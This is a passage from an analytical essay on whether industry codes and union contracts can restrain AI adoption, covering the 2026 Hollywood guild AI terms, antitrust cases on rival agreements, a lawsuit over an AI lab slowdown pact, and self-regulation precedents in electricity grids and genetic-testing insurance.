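The writers' 2026 contract adds a similar notice requirement for scripts, according to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*. It also keeps the protections writers won in 2023, including a duty to disclose AI-generated material (The A.V. Club, *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*) and a ban on forcing writers to use AI.

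The most contested clause covers "synthetics", AI-generated characters that look like human actors but aren't copies of anyone in particular. Studios agree that they don't intend to use one in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" compared with both a human actor and a digital replica. A studio that wants to use one must notify the union and bargain. If it breaks these terms, the union can seek damages through arbitration, and these needn't be limited to what an actor would have earned.

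TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that people had expected the union to propose a simpler rule, under which studios would pay a synthetic performer's notional wages into a fund. The idea was nicknamed the "Tilly Tax" after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. Two studio sources said it was a nonstarter because their use of synthetics was still hypothetical. For the same reason, no arbitrator had interpreted the clause when the deal went to actors for a vote.

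The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", which looks like a serious weakness. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, argues that the uncertainty deters studios because they can't know what an arbitrator will decide. He was promoting the deal to his members at the time, but he has a point about scheduling. He expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, and a producer who has booked a soundstage may prefer to hire an actor rather than wait. But the vagueness could just as easily hurt the union. If the first arbitrator accepts that finishing a film sooner counts as significant additional value, other studios will soon make the same argument.

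### Why a union changes the incentive to cheat

The contract doesn't cap damages at the actor's lost pay, which can make breaches easier to deter. Suppose an actor would cost a studio $100,000 and a synthetic would cost $20,000, so that using the synthetic in breach of the contract saves $80,000. If damages were capped at the actor's lost pay, the union would need more than an 80% chance of detecting the breach and winning to make it unprofitable. If an arbitrator might award $300,000, a 27% chance would be enough.

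The union also has a good chance of detecting a breach, because films are public, its members work on set, and actors will quickly ask who played a part that none of them got. It is much harder to detect that an insurer has stopped reviewing refusals.

Detecting a cheat only helps if someone is willing to act on it. Rival studios would be as reluctant to punish a cheat as the honest insurers in the earlier example, and some would be considering cheating themselves. The union is more willing because its members lose work when a studio cheats. It also already employs people to pursue claims, and a successful claim punishes only the studio that broke the contract.

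A studio has less to gain from quitting the Alliance than an ordinary trade-association member has from quitting its association. A chemical company could leave its association and keep selling chemicals, but a studio that left the Alliance would still need actors, and the union could demand the same AI terms before letting them work for it. The ban on using replicas during a strike helps protect the union's bargaining power. If studios could finish their films with copies of the striking actors, a strike would cost them much less, and they would have less reason to keep to the contract.

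However, the union's power depends on studios wanting something only its members can provide, and AI could improve enough in four years that studios need actors less. Producers outside the contract are a more immediate threat. A new company that makes whole films with synthetics doesn't need the union, and it could undercut the studios that do. The studios might then argue in 2030 that the limits are driving them out of business.

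It would also be hard to copy the arrangement in sectors where the people harmed don't work for the company or sell it anything. Health insurers don't bargain with a patients' organisation that could take them to arbitration for wrongly refusing coverage. Hospitals do bargain with nurses' unions in some places, and a union could ask for a rule requiring a nurse to approve any change an AI makes to a patient's treatment. But the union would be bargaining over nurses' jobs as well as patients' safety, so it might oppose an AI monitor that catches infections earlier if the hospital planned to use it to employ fewer nurses at night.

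## Does competition law let rivals agree to hold back?

Hollywood's studios accepted the same limits on AI at the same time. American competition law mostly allows that kind of deal because courts exempt terms that employers reach by bargaining with a union. The exemption would not have protected the studios if they had agreed among themselves, without the actors, not to use synthetic performers. A trade association's code is usually this kind of unprotected agreement, because it limits what competing members may do.

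Competition law usually allows rivals to agree on how to do something safely, but they run into legal trouble when they agree on whether or when to do it. A good motive helps them less than one might expect.

### How American courts judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, bans agreements in restraint of trade. Almost every contract restrains somebody, so courts read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints.

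Some agreements are illegal per se, which means that courts condemn them without asking whether they did any harm. These include agreements among competitors to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or simply produce less. If ten insurers agreed on a premium, they couldn't defend themselves by proving that the premium was fair. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges over such agreements.

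Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which has three steps.

1. The person suing shows that the agreement substantially harmed competition in some market, for example by raising prices or reducing choice.
2. The companies show that it also helped competition, perhaps by making their product better.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

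Defendants usually win under the rule of reason, but if they lose a private case, the court triples the damages and each company in the agreement is liable for the whole sum. If a code cost customers $40m, they could collect $120m from a single member, which would have no right to make the others pay their share.

### The engineers' safety defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers had an ethics rule against competitive bidding by its members. A client had to choose an engineer before discussing the price. When the Justice Department sued, the society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to skimp on their work and lead to unsafe buildings.

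The Supreme Court rejected this defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. U.S.* (1978). Justice Stevens accepted that bad engineering can be dangerous. But he held that companies can't defend an agreement under the rule of reason by arguing that competition itself is harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The engineers would have to ask Congress for any exception for dangerous services.

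Quinn (1980) stressed how little the ruling required in *The United States Supreme Court Decision*, a legal brief for engineers. The society couldn't stop its members from bidding, but each engineer could still independently refuse to bid, including because they thought it unsafe.

This ruling makes AI codes harder to defend. The earlier argument for a code, that competition pushes all ten insurers to drop their clinical reviews, may be right, but it closely resembles the engineers' argument.

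An association would do better to argue that its code helps the market work. Patients can't tell which insurers check their AI's refusals, so an insurer can't win customers by being careful. If every member met the same standard and published how often patients overturned its refusals on appeal, patients could compare insurers. Courts will consider this defence because it is about improving competition, even if the code itself is the same.

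Courts will still want evidence that an agreement to hold back prevents harm. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of Indiana dentists who had agreed not to send X-rays to insurers. The dentists argued that an insurer who saw only an X-ray might refuse to pay for treatment the patient needed. The worry was plausible, and many people now have the same one about insurers using AI. But the dentists couldn't show that this had happened, and the Court thought insurers and patients could decide for themselves what information they wanted.

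### When customers can't judge quality

Another dentists' group, the California Dental Association, did better. About three-quarters of the state's dentists belonged to it, and its code banned false or misleading advertising. In practice the association also blocked many advertisements for discounts and nearly all claims about quality. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, ruled against it after a fairly brief analysis. An appeals court upheld the ruling, treating the harm to competition as obvious.

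In *California Dental* (1999), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the harm wasn't obvious enough for a "quick look", a shortened version of the rule of reason. Patients find it hard to judge dental work, so a ban on claims that nobody can check might protect them and help honest dentists compete. The Court sent the case back for fuller analysis, and the FTC eventually lost.

This helps an association whose members use AI, because most patients and bank customers know even less about a company's AI than about their dentist. A court would probably examine the effects of a rule against advertising an AI tool as "error-free" in full before deciding whether the rule is legal. The Court didn't hold that the dentists' code was good for patients, though. It also confirmed that the FTC can pursue a non-profit association that brings its members substantial economic benefits.

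### Who writes the rules

*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned electrical conduit, the tubing that protects wires inside a building. Most conduit was steel. Indian Head made a plastic version and asked the National Fire Protection Association, a private body, to approve plastic conduit in its electrical code, which many state and local governments adopted as law. The request raised a real safety question because burning plastic could give off toxic fumes.

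An expert panel supported the proposal, but it still needed approval at the association's annual meeting. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. Organisers told the recruits where to sit and directed them with walkie-talkies and hand signals. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

The steel companies hadn't broken the association's rules. Allied Tube, the largest of them, argued that it had in effect been lobbying governments, which American law protects even when competitors do it together. The Supreme Court disagreed, because people with a financial interest in the decision had made it inside a private body. Indian Head kept its damages award, which was $3.8m before tripling. The Court also recognised that private safety standards can benefit consumers if the process for setting them relies on expert judgement and prevents biased members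 from controlling it.

A hospital association that chooses which AI tools its members may buy could easily repeat the steel companies' mistake. Suppose three hospitals on its committee sell their own scan-reading software, and the committee sets a test that only their software passes. A rival vendor's claim would be much like Indian Head's.

Formal status as a state agency doesn't solve the problem either. North Carolina's dental board was a state agency, but six of its eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. When beauty salons and shopping-mall kiosks began whitening teeth, dentists complained, mostly about the low prices. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering these businesses and their suppliers to stop.

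States are normally immune from federal antitrust law when they restrict competition. But in *North Carolina Dental* (2015) the Supreme Court held that a board controlled by people who work in the market it regulates shares this immunity only if the state actively supervises it. A state official with no stake in the market has to review the board's decisions and be able to veto or change them. A state bar run by practising lawyers would therefore risk antitrust liability if it drove cheap AI legal services out of business without such a review.

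### What the European Union allows

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements that restrict competition either "by object" (they are harmful by nature) or by effect. Companies in Europe can always try to justify an agreement, unlike American companies facing a per se charge. They have to show that it brings real benefits, that consumers get a fair share of them, that the restriction is indispensable and that enough competition remains.

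The European Commission explained how it applies these tests in its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. A technical standard will normally be lawful if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, every company can get access to the standard on fair terms, and nobody has to comply. A code that penalizes members for not complying fails the last condition, so it can't rely on this assurance. It may still be lawful, but the association has to justify it in detail.

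The guidelines have a second route, for sustainability standards, which does let companies bind themselves. It has six conditions.

- The process is open and transparent.
- Companies that don't want to join aren't forced to comply.
- Members may go further than the standard.
- They exchange only the sensitive information that the standard needs.
- Outsiders can use the standard too.
- Either prices don't rise much and quality doesn't fall much, or the members together hold no more than 20% of any affected market.

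A code on AI may or may not count as a sustainability standard. The Commission's examples of sustainability goals include cutting pollution, upholding human rights and protecting animal welfare. The list is open-ended, so an association might argue that it covers keeping AI from wrongly denying people medical treatment. It would be harder to argue that it covers a rule to stop a bank's AI agent from losing the bank's own money.

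The Commission has sometimes allowed rivals to withdraw a product. In 1999 it approved an agreement by manufacturers with over 90% of European washing-machine sales to stop making or importing the least energy-efficient models. Customers would pay more for a machine, but they would also get much of the benefit through lower electricity bills.

The European Commission has also punished rivals for agreeing to hold back. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875m for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the agreement. The agreement broke competition law because it limited how good the carmakers' technology would be, even though it didn't fix prices.

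### Two invented codes

Suppose ten banks hold 80% of a country's current accounts, and their association wants a code on AI agents that make payments for customers. The association could write either of the following codes.

| | The safeguards code | The waiting code |
|---|---|---|
| Main rule | An agent needs a spending limit, a person's approval above $10,000 and a tested off-switch | No member may offer an agent before 1 January 2029 |
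| Who can comply and still launch | Any bank, with any vendor's product, as soon as it is ready | Nobody before the date |
| Evidence | Published data on fraud and errors, reviewed every year | The board's judgement |
| Who writes it | An open committee that includes small banks, vendors and customers | The ten chief executives |
| Information shared | Reports of incidents | Launch plans |
| Reason for expulsion | A missing safeguard, after a hearing | Launching early |

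An American court would almost certainly judge the safeguards code under the rule of reason. Suppose the code raises each customer's fees by $1 a year and saves each customer $3 in fraud losses. A plaintiff could point to the higher fees, but the banks could answer that customers are getting a safer account. A safer account is a better product, so the banks wouldn't have to claim that competition is dangerous.

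The $10,000 rule is the code's weakest point. A small company might build a service that works without human approval and makes fewer mistakes than the banks' staff. The rule would shut the company out of the association, and perhaps out of the market if customers came to expect membership. The association could reduce this risk by accepting any method that achieves the same error rate.

The waiting code carries much more legal risk. It looks like an agreement to limit output, so a court might well treat it as illegal per se. The banks could argue that AI agents are too new for such a quick judgement, and they might succeed. They would then have to explain why a bank with a demonstrably safe agent must wait until 2029. If they answered that they would otherwise all have to hurry, they would be making nearly the same defence that failed for the engineers. Sharing launch plans would add to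 the risk, because each bank would learn that its rivals were not about to launch first.

A partial precedent is the case American carmakers settled in 1969, in which the Justice Department accused them of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, partly by agreeing to install them only on a common date. The banks would be delaying a risk rather than a safeguard, but their agreement would also stop a company that was ready early from offering its product.

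In the EU, the waiting code would probably count as a restriction by object. The banks could still argue that its benefits justify it, but they would struggle to show that a fixed date was indispensable when a safety test would achieve the same result.

Expelling a member adds to the risk under either code, and how much it adds depends on what the member loses. In a 1985 case about an office-supplies cooperative that had expelled a retailer, the Supreme Court held that expulsion isn't illegal per se unless the group has market power or controls something that companies need in order to compete. The ten banks could expel a member from their annual conference fairly safely, but cutting it off from a shared payment network would be riskier. An expulsion harsh enough to deter cheating is therefore also more likely to attract a lawsuit.

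The simplest way to fix the waiting code would be to replace the date with a test, so that each bank could launch its own agent once it passed. A good agent has to be able to pass the test, and someone other than the banks' chief executives should grade it. Otherwise the test would hold back launches just as the date did. The banks could also lobby together for a law that sets a date. US law protects this joint lobbying as long as the banks don't start enforcing the date themselves.

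### The lawsuit against the AI labs

In September 2026 a dispute over something closer to the waiting code reached a federal court. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the industry to slow AI development. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that he wanted the US government to mediate or at least enable talks between the labs. He wrote that the government needn't take part but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

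Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the slowdown the same day but disagreed about the waiver. He said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin the work. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that he said this two days after Amodei's essay, and that a day later OpenAI's policy chief said its joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun some weeks before.

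Amodei and Altman may have had different activities in mind. Competitors can probably compare safety tests without a waiver, but agreeing on how fast to release better models is much riskier. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller thinks existing law gives the labs more room for collective safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

On 18 September, four subscribers to the labs' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and that this makes a paid subscription worth less. They want triple damages and a court order, and hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

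Stan quotes the plaintiffs' claim that the deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead as proof of intent. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Huamani adds that they don't object to a lab slowing down on its own, or to the labs asking Congress for an exemption.

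Proving an agreement may be the plaintiffs' hardest task. Four executives can publicly support the same idea without agreeing to anything, and the law lets each company slow down for its own reasons. The weeks of joint work could help the plaintiffs, but only if the companies discussed the pace of development and not just how to test models. Nobody had reported a ruling by early December, so the case was apparently still at an early stage.

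### Waiver, guidance or neither?

Amodei's request met resistance in Washington. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both an exemption and new regulation. Speaking for himself, he worried that the two together would protect big companies from new competitors. Republican senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration made much the same complaint as Ferguson.

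Opposition also came from outside the Republican Party. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in a left-leaning magazine. But the idea had some support in Congress. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. According to the plaintiffs, Congress had not enacted any exemption by the time they sued.

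The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (17 November 2026) asked a panel of competition experts whether agreements to slow or coordinate the release of AI needed special protection. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another thought a standard-setting organisation might handle the safety concerns under existing law.

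In reply, one expert worried about letting officials weigh safety against lost competition at all. The expert said that the engineers' case arguably rules this out, and that accepting safety as an excuse would invite many other excuses. If so, a lab or a bank can't just prove that a delay would save lives. It has to show that the agreement improves competition, or get Congress to change the law.

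Guidance would be useful partly because so little exists. The FTC and the Justice Department issued guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in the last weeks of the Biden administration without replacing them, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) complained. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) points out that companies lost several safe harbours as a result. The agencies were working on new guidelines in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

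A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. An association with a draft AI code could do this now. But neither a letter nor new guidelines would stop customers from suing, as the labs' customers did. Only Congress can give companies firm protection against these lawsuits, which is a reason to take Amodei's request more seriously than the panel did.

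The European Commission can't waive Article 101, but it gives informal guidance on new questions, and companies can still argue that an agreement meets the four conditions. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, therefore exaggerates slightly in saying that Amodei has "nobody to ask" for a waiver in Europe.

Supporters of clearer rules worry most that fear of breaking competition law will stop companies from cooperating. Lawfare argues that even the perception of a risk can deter cautious companies, and suggests safe harbours or a law modelled on the exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, which covered only models that were already public. Competition law may explain that limit, but the companies also had commercial reasons not to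 show each other unreleased models.

### What this means for companies that use AI

The Sherman Act applies to hospitals and banks as well as AI labs, so a ruling against a slowdown among labs would make the waiting code look even riskier. The ruling would matter much less for the safeguards code, because the lawsuit is about how fast products improve, not how a company supervises them.

Adopters would find it harder than the labs to deny that they had an agreement. The labs can argue that their executives only expressed similar opinions, but an association with a written code, a list of members and a penalty for breaking the code has already documented its agreement. Any case would therefore depend on whether the code was reasonable.

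A code for companies that adopt AI also gives different people a reason to sue than an agreement among AI labs would. The labs' customers might complain that their chatbot improved too slowly. A code for adopters affects AI vendors too, and a vendor that loses sixty hospital customers at once has far more reason to sue than any single patient does. An association takes less legal risk if it specifies what a tool must do and lets each member choose the vendor.

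Most adopters' codes have carried little legal risk so far because they restrict little. For the same reason, "regulatory cartel" was a poor description of CHAI. An association that writes firmer limits should expect more scrutiny, especially if its members dominate their market.

That dominance can be local. In a city where two hospital groups treat nearly everyone, an agreement between them not to use AI for some service would leave patients almost nowhere else to go. The roughly sixty health insurers in the prior authorization pledge also compete in many different places, so counting competitors nationally might make a code look less harmful than it would be in a particular city.

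## Do a sector's own rules lead to law or take its place?

An association that wants a strict limit on AI, but fears that competition law forbids it from setting one, can ask the legislature to impose the limit. Many associations, however, write codes in the hope that a modest rule of their own will prevent a stricter law. This seems to have worked, at least for a while, for the British games companies that sell loot boxes.

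A code can also lead to a law, by showing either that a rule is workable or that companies won't follow it without penalties. Both have happened in electricity, life insurance and online privacy.

### How much restraint it takes to stop a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by the economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, presents a theory of how companies' self-restraint can take the place of law. In this theory, companies first choose how far to restrain themselves. People who want stricter rules then decide whether to campaign for a law, which takes time and money. If they do campaign, both sides lobby and the legislature sets a standard. The companies anticipate this, so they restrain themselves just enough that a campaign is no longer worth the time and money.

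Suppose patients' groups want a law that makes a clinician spend ten minutes on every refusal an insurer's AI drafts. Each minute spares patients $10m of harm a year and costs the insurers $4m. A campaign would cost the groups $30m and would certainly succeed. If the insurers do nothing, the groups will campaign, because the law is worth $100m to patients. If the insurers have already promised seven minutes, the law would add only three more, worth $30m. The groups won't campaign, because they would spend as much as patients would gain.

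| Outcome in the first year | Patients | Insurers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No code, then a law requiring ten minutes | +$70m | -$40m | +$30m |
| A seven-minute code and no campaign | +$70m | -$28m | +$42m |
| A four-minute code and no campaign | +$40m | -$16m | +$24m |

The seven-minute code leaves patients as well off as they would have been under the law after paying for their campaign, and it saves the insurers $12m. Maxwell and his colleagues work out when self-regulation leaves everyone at least as well off as a law would, once the cost of influencing policy is included.

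The cheaper it is to campaign, the more the insurers have to promise. If a campaign cost $10m, they would have to promise nine minutes to prevent it. If it cost $90m, one minute would be enough, and above $100m they would not need to promise anything. Maxwell and his colleagues tested this idea with American data on toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. Companies cut their releases more where membership was higher, as the theory predicts, though those places may differ in other ways too.

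The four-minute code in the table is the bad case. Suppose legislators lose interest after hearing about the code, cutting a campaign's chance of success to 50%. Winning would add six minutes, worth $60m, but a 50% chance of winning is worth only $30m. Four minutes is therefore enough to prevent the campaign, and patients end up $30m worse off than if the insurers had promised nothing.

Patients can also lose if the insurers promise seven minutes but give only one, and the groups believe the promise. Or the insurers might keep the promise only until the groups disband, and the groups would then have to pay for a second campaign. Figures for a single year also make the code look better than it is compared with a law, because a law could protect patients for decades after one campaign.

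The ten insurers still have to trust one another, because one that secretly dropped its reviews would save the $2.8m that the code costs it in the example. If the patients' groups noticed, they would find it worthwhile to campaign for a law again, and the cheat would soon pay $4m under that law, as would every other insurer. The threat of a law can therefore discourage insurers from cheating on the code, but only in ways that outsiders can see.

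Later theory is also mixed. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, find that self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, accept that replacing law with private rules may sometimes benefit society, but say this depends on companies making a genuine effort.

### What people want after hearing about a code

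The bad case assumes that a code makes people less keen on a law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this with experiments that measured how American voters, environmental activists and government officials responded to voluntary programmes in which companies limited their own environmental damage. The experiments covered six environmental issues, according to Dana and Nadler.

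Relatively modest programmes made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The voters' reaction is perhaps unsurprising, since few of them follow environmental policy closely. The reaction of activists and officials is more worrying, because a legislature would rely on them to notice that a programme was weak.

The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. This is awkward for trade associations, because the near-universal membership a code needs to protect the sector also makes it most effective at heading off a law. So much of the sector signed the health insurers' pledge on prior authorization that it is well suited both to protecting the sector and to heading off a law.

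The experiments can't show whether the participants were making a mistake. If a voluntary programme has already removed part of the harm, a law is worth less, as in the seven-minute example. And people who express less support for a law in a survey might still vote for it. But the results are some evidence that the four-minute example could happen in practice.

### Electricity: the industry asked for the law

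In 1965 a blackout cut power to about 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada. In response, utilities founded an organisation in 1968 that is now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). It wrote rules for running the grid, such as how quickly operators must return the grid to a safe state after losing a power line. Compliance was voluntary, and NERC relied on peer pressure.

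Utilities had good reason to comply, because their grids are connected and one company's failure can cause blackouts in the next state. But in the 1990s the government opened the wholesale power market to competition. Neighbouring utilities that had helped each other as local monopolies became rivals, and some could now gain by ignoring a costly rule. By the late 1990s NERC was asking Congress to make its standards mandatory. The Senate passed a bill in 2000, but the House did not, and later versions stalled along with the larger energy bills that contained them.

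On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees. The alarm software at the local utility, FirstEnergy, had failed without the utility's operators realising, so they didn't react in time. The failure spread, and about 50 million people lost power. A joint American and Canadian task force found seven violations of NERC's voluntary rules, and its top recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties.

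NERC then acquired legal power in four steps.

1. In April 2005 it replaced its old policies with standards written so that somebody could measure compliance.
2. In August 2005 Congress told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to certify one organisation to write and enforce reliability standards. The law required that organisation to be independent of the companies it would regulate.
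3. In July 2006 FERC chose NERC.
4. In March 2007 FERC approved 83 of the 107 standards that NERC had submitted. They became binding that June, with penalties of up to $1m per day for each violation.

NERC's case doesn't fit the theory of pre-emption very well, since NERC itself wanted the law. Its careful members were already paying to follow the rules and still suffered when a neighbour didn't. The existing rulebook probably saved years, because FERC could review 107 standards instead of starting from nothing. But NERC had a rulebook and was lobbying for a law well before the 2003 blackout, and Congress acted only afterward.

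It is hard to tell whether compliance improved. Utilities reported thousands of violations after 2007, many of them their own, but nobody had kept comparable records when the rules were voluntary. NERC's reports show only a few outages a year from trees growing into major lines, which looks good. But NERC began collecting those reports after the blackout, so there is no long earlier series to compare them with.

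Florida Power & Light agreed to pay a $25m penalty after a blackout in 2008, but large blackouts haven't stopped. One in September 2011 cut off 2.7 million customers in the American south-west and Mexico.

Cold weather provides more telling evidence, because the mandatory standards didn't at first cover it properly. After a freeze shut down power plants in Texas and neighbouring states in February 2011, FERC and NERC staff recommended that owners protect their plants against the cold. NERC published voluntary guidance. Ten years later a worse storm cut power to more than 4.5 million people in Texas, and more than 200 died. Investigators found that most plant failures caused by freezing happened at temperatures the equipment was supposed to withstand.

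NERC's first mandatory cold-weather standards took effect in 2023, and plants seem to have coped better with the storms of January 2024. The standards may not fully explain the improvement, because those storms differed from earlier ones and owners had just seen what happened in Texas. But the industry had the same association and engineers before the standards, when recommendations alone left many plants unprepared.

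### Genetic tests: the British agreement

Life insurance is the closest parallel to a limit on AI, because it involves competing companies giving up a profitable use of information. An insurer that learns from a genetic test that an applicant carries a gene for a fatal disease can charge more or refuse cover. If its rivals ignore such results, it can keep the customers who cost less to insure and leave the others to them. But people who expect insurers to use test results this way may avoid a test that could save their lives.

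British insurers have restricted their use of genetic tests since 2001, under an agreement between the government and the Association of British Insurers (ABI). The UK government's review of the agreement, *Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance* (2026), describes its sixth version. Insurers may never press an applicant to take a test. The only predictive test (a test of somebody without symptoms) whose result they may ask for is the one for Huntington's disease, and only for life insurance above £500,000. They can still use diagnostic tests, which confirm a disease in somebody who has symptoms.

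The code looks strong on paper. It has no expiry date, and insurers must follow it to belong to the ABI, which has more than 300 members. Most insurers outside the ABI have signed too. An insurer that wants to use another predictive test has to apply to the government, which asks at least four experts to review the request. No insurer has applied in over 20 years.

The monitoring is weaker. Insurers count their own test results and complaints and report the numbers to the ABI. They recorded five complaints in 2024, and *Few genetic test complaints against insurers* (Browne, 2025) reports three in 2023. The government takes the low number as a sign that the code is reassuring people, but someone who gets a high quote may not know why, or that the code exists. Insurers also received 2,700 predictive results in 2024. They are supposed to ignore these unless a result helps the applicant or falls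 under the Huntington's exception, but the published figures don't show what they did with them.

The code may also have lasted because it costs insurers little. On a £200,000 policy for a customer with a 0.1% chance of dying in a given year, the expected payout that year is £200. If one applicant in 500 has had a test showing a 0.5% risk, the expected payout for that applicant is £1,000. Having to ignore the result would raise the insurer's average cost by £1.60 per policy, or less than 1%. The insurer can still use family history, which provides some of the same information as the test. The Huntington's exception covers large policies, where an undisclosed test result would cost an insurer most.

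These figures are invented, but the real cost will probably rise because the government plans to make genetic testing a routine part of healthcare in England, and people who learn they are at high risk have a reason to buy more insurance. AI could also weaken the code. According to the review, AI can make highly accurate health predictions from existing data without a genetic test. An insurer whose model inferred the same risk from an applicant's prescriptions might defeat the code's purpose while complying with its wording.

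### Genetic tests: the Australian moratorium

In 2018 an Australian parliamentary committee recommended a ban similar to Britain's. The government didn't respond, and the Financial Services Council, the industry association, wrote its own moratorium, which began in July 2019. A-GLIMMER (2022), an interim report from a government-funded research project led by Monash University, lists the differences between the two. The table also includes the law that has since replaced the moratorium's limits.

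| | British code | Australian moratorium | Australian Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made it | The government and the ABI | The industry association | Parliament |
| Death cover protected | All, except from Huntington's results above £500,000 | Up to A$500,000 (about £270,000) | All |
| Income cover protected | All | Up to A$4,000 a month | All |
| End date | None | June 2024, later removed | None, with a review after five years |
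| Who checks | Insurers, reporting to the ABI | Insurers, reporting to their association | The financial regulator |
| Cost of a breach | At most, loss of ABI membership | Nothing a court could enforce | Fines |

The limits were tighter than they look. They applied to a customer's total cover across all insurers. Somebody who applied for income cover of A$5,000 a month also lost protection for any other cover in the application, however small. By May 2022 the average Australian mortgage was more than A$615,000, so a policy large enough to pay off a mortgage would often have fallen outside the moratorium.

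The industry's data were also poor. In most cases where an insurer had used a genetic result against an applicant, it had recorded both the disease and the kind of test as "other" or "don't know". A-GLIMMER's researchers found it hard to see how an insurer could have based a decision on a result it couldn't identify. The association said it wouldn't ask its members for the missing details. Before its own review of the moratorium had begun, it had announced that disclosing tests did no harm to applications.

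A-GLIMMER surveyed doctors, genetic counsellors, patients, researchers and the public. The moratorium seems to have helped somewhat, since 76% of health professionals said it had resolved some of their concerns. But 39% still reported that patients delayed tests because of life insurance, and 18% reported that patients declined them.

Few of the people the moratorium was meant to reassure had heard of it. Tiller, Bakshi and colleagues (2023), in *Community concerns about genetic discrimination in life insurance persist in Australia*, surveyed 367 people who had taken or could have taken a genetic test. Only 16% of those who answered the question knew about the moratorium, and most of them said it hadn't influenced their decision about testing. A code can't remove people's fear of being tested if they don't know it exists, even if every insurer obeys it.

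The project also found breaches. According to Monash University's *Laws needed to prevent gene-based life insurance discrimination*, some insurers asked applicants about genetic testing when the moratorium forbade it, and applicants had no effective way to seek redress. Insurance Business' *CALI responds to calls for ban on genetic test results* notes that the final report didn't name these insurers. A-GLIMMER's *Final Stakeholder Report of the Australian Genetics and Life Insurance Moratorium* concluded that the moratorium was inadequate and that legislation should replace it.

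The surveys are better evidence of fear than of how often insurers broke the rules. Tiller and colleagues recruited largely through patient groups, and 76% of the tested respondents who gave their result had a positive one, so the respondents had unusually strong reasons to worry. Some respondents who had trouble getting insurance had applied before 2019 or had already developed a disease, which the moratorium let insurers consider. The Actuaries Institute's *Genetics and life insurance* said the research didn't fully support a ban, but agreed that some findings called for further action.

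In 2023 the life insurers moved to a new association, the Council of Australian Life Insurers. According to *Uninsurable because of a genetic test*, a study of consumers' views, the council took over the industry's code of practice, which now included the moratorium. Including the moratorium in the code removed its end date but left the insurers regulating themselves.

Australia's Parliament passed a ban on 1 April 2026, and it came into force on 8 October. Regulation Tomorrow's *Protecting genetic information is no joke* (2026) explains that an insurer may not seek or use genetic information when deciding whether to offer life insurance or on what terms. An insurer can use a result only if the customer volunteered it, consented in writing and is no worse off because of its use. Insurers can still consider a disease a doctor has diagnosed. The maximum civil penalty is 5,000 penalty units,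 about A$1.65m at the rate when the Act passed.

The Act closes some gaps that insurers might have used. Asking for an applicant's full medical file can count as seeking genetic information, because the file may contain a genetic test. An insurer also remains liable if it pays another company to assess applicants, which would matter if that company used AI. Customers can take complaints to Australia's financial complaints service, according to the Australian Treasury's *Legislation passed to ban the use of adverse genetic testing results* (2026). By early December the ban was less than two months old, so it was too soon to know whether more people were getting tested.

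The British code's terms are clearly more generous than the Australian code's, but it's hard to say whether the British code worked better, because the two countries have measured different things. Australia paid researchers to ask thousands of questions, while Britain mostly counted complaints. The British government has heard anecdotes about people delaying tests because of insurance, and it now plans to find out how common this is. A survey like A-GLIMMER's might find a good deal of fear about insurance in Britain too.

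### Online privacy: codes that came and went

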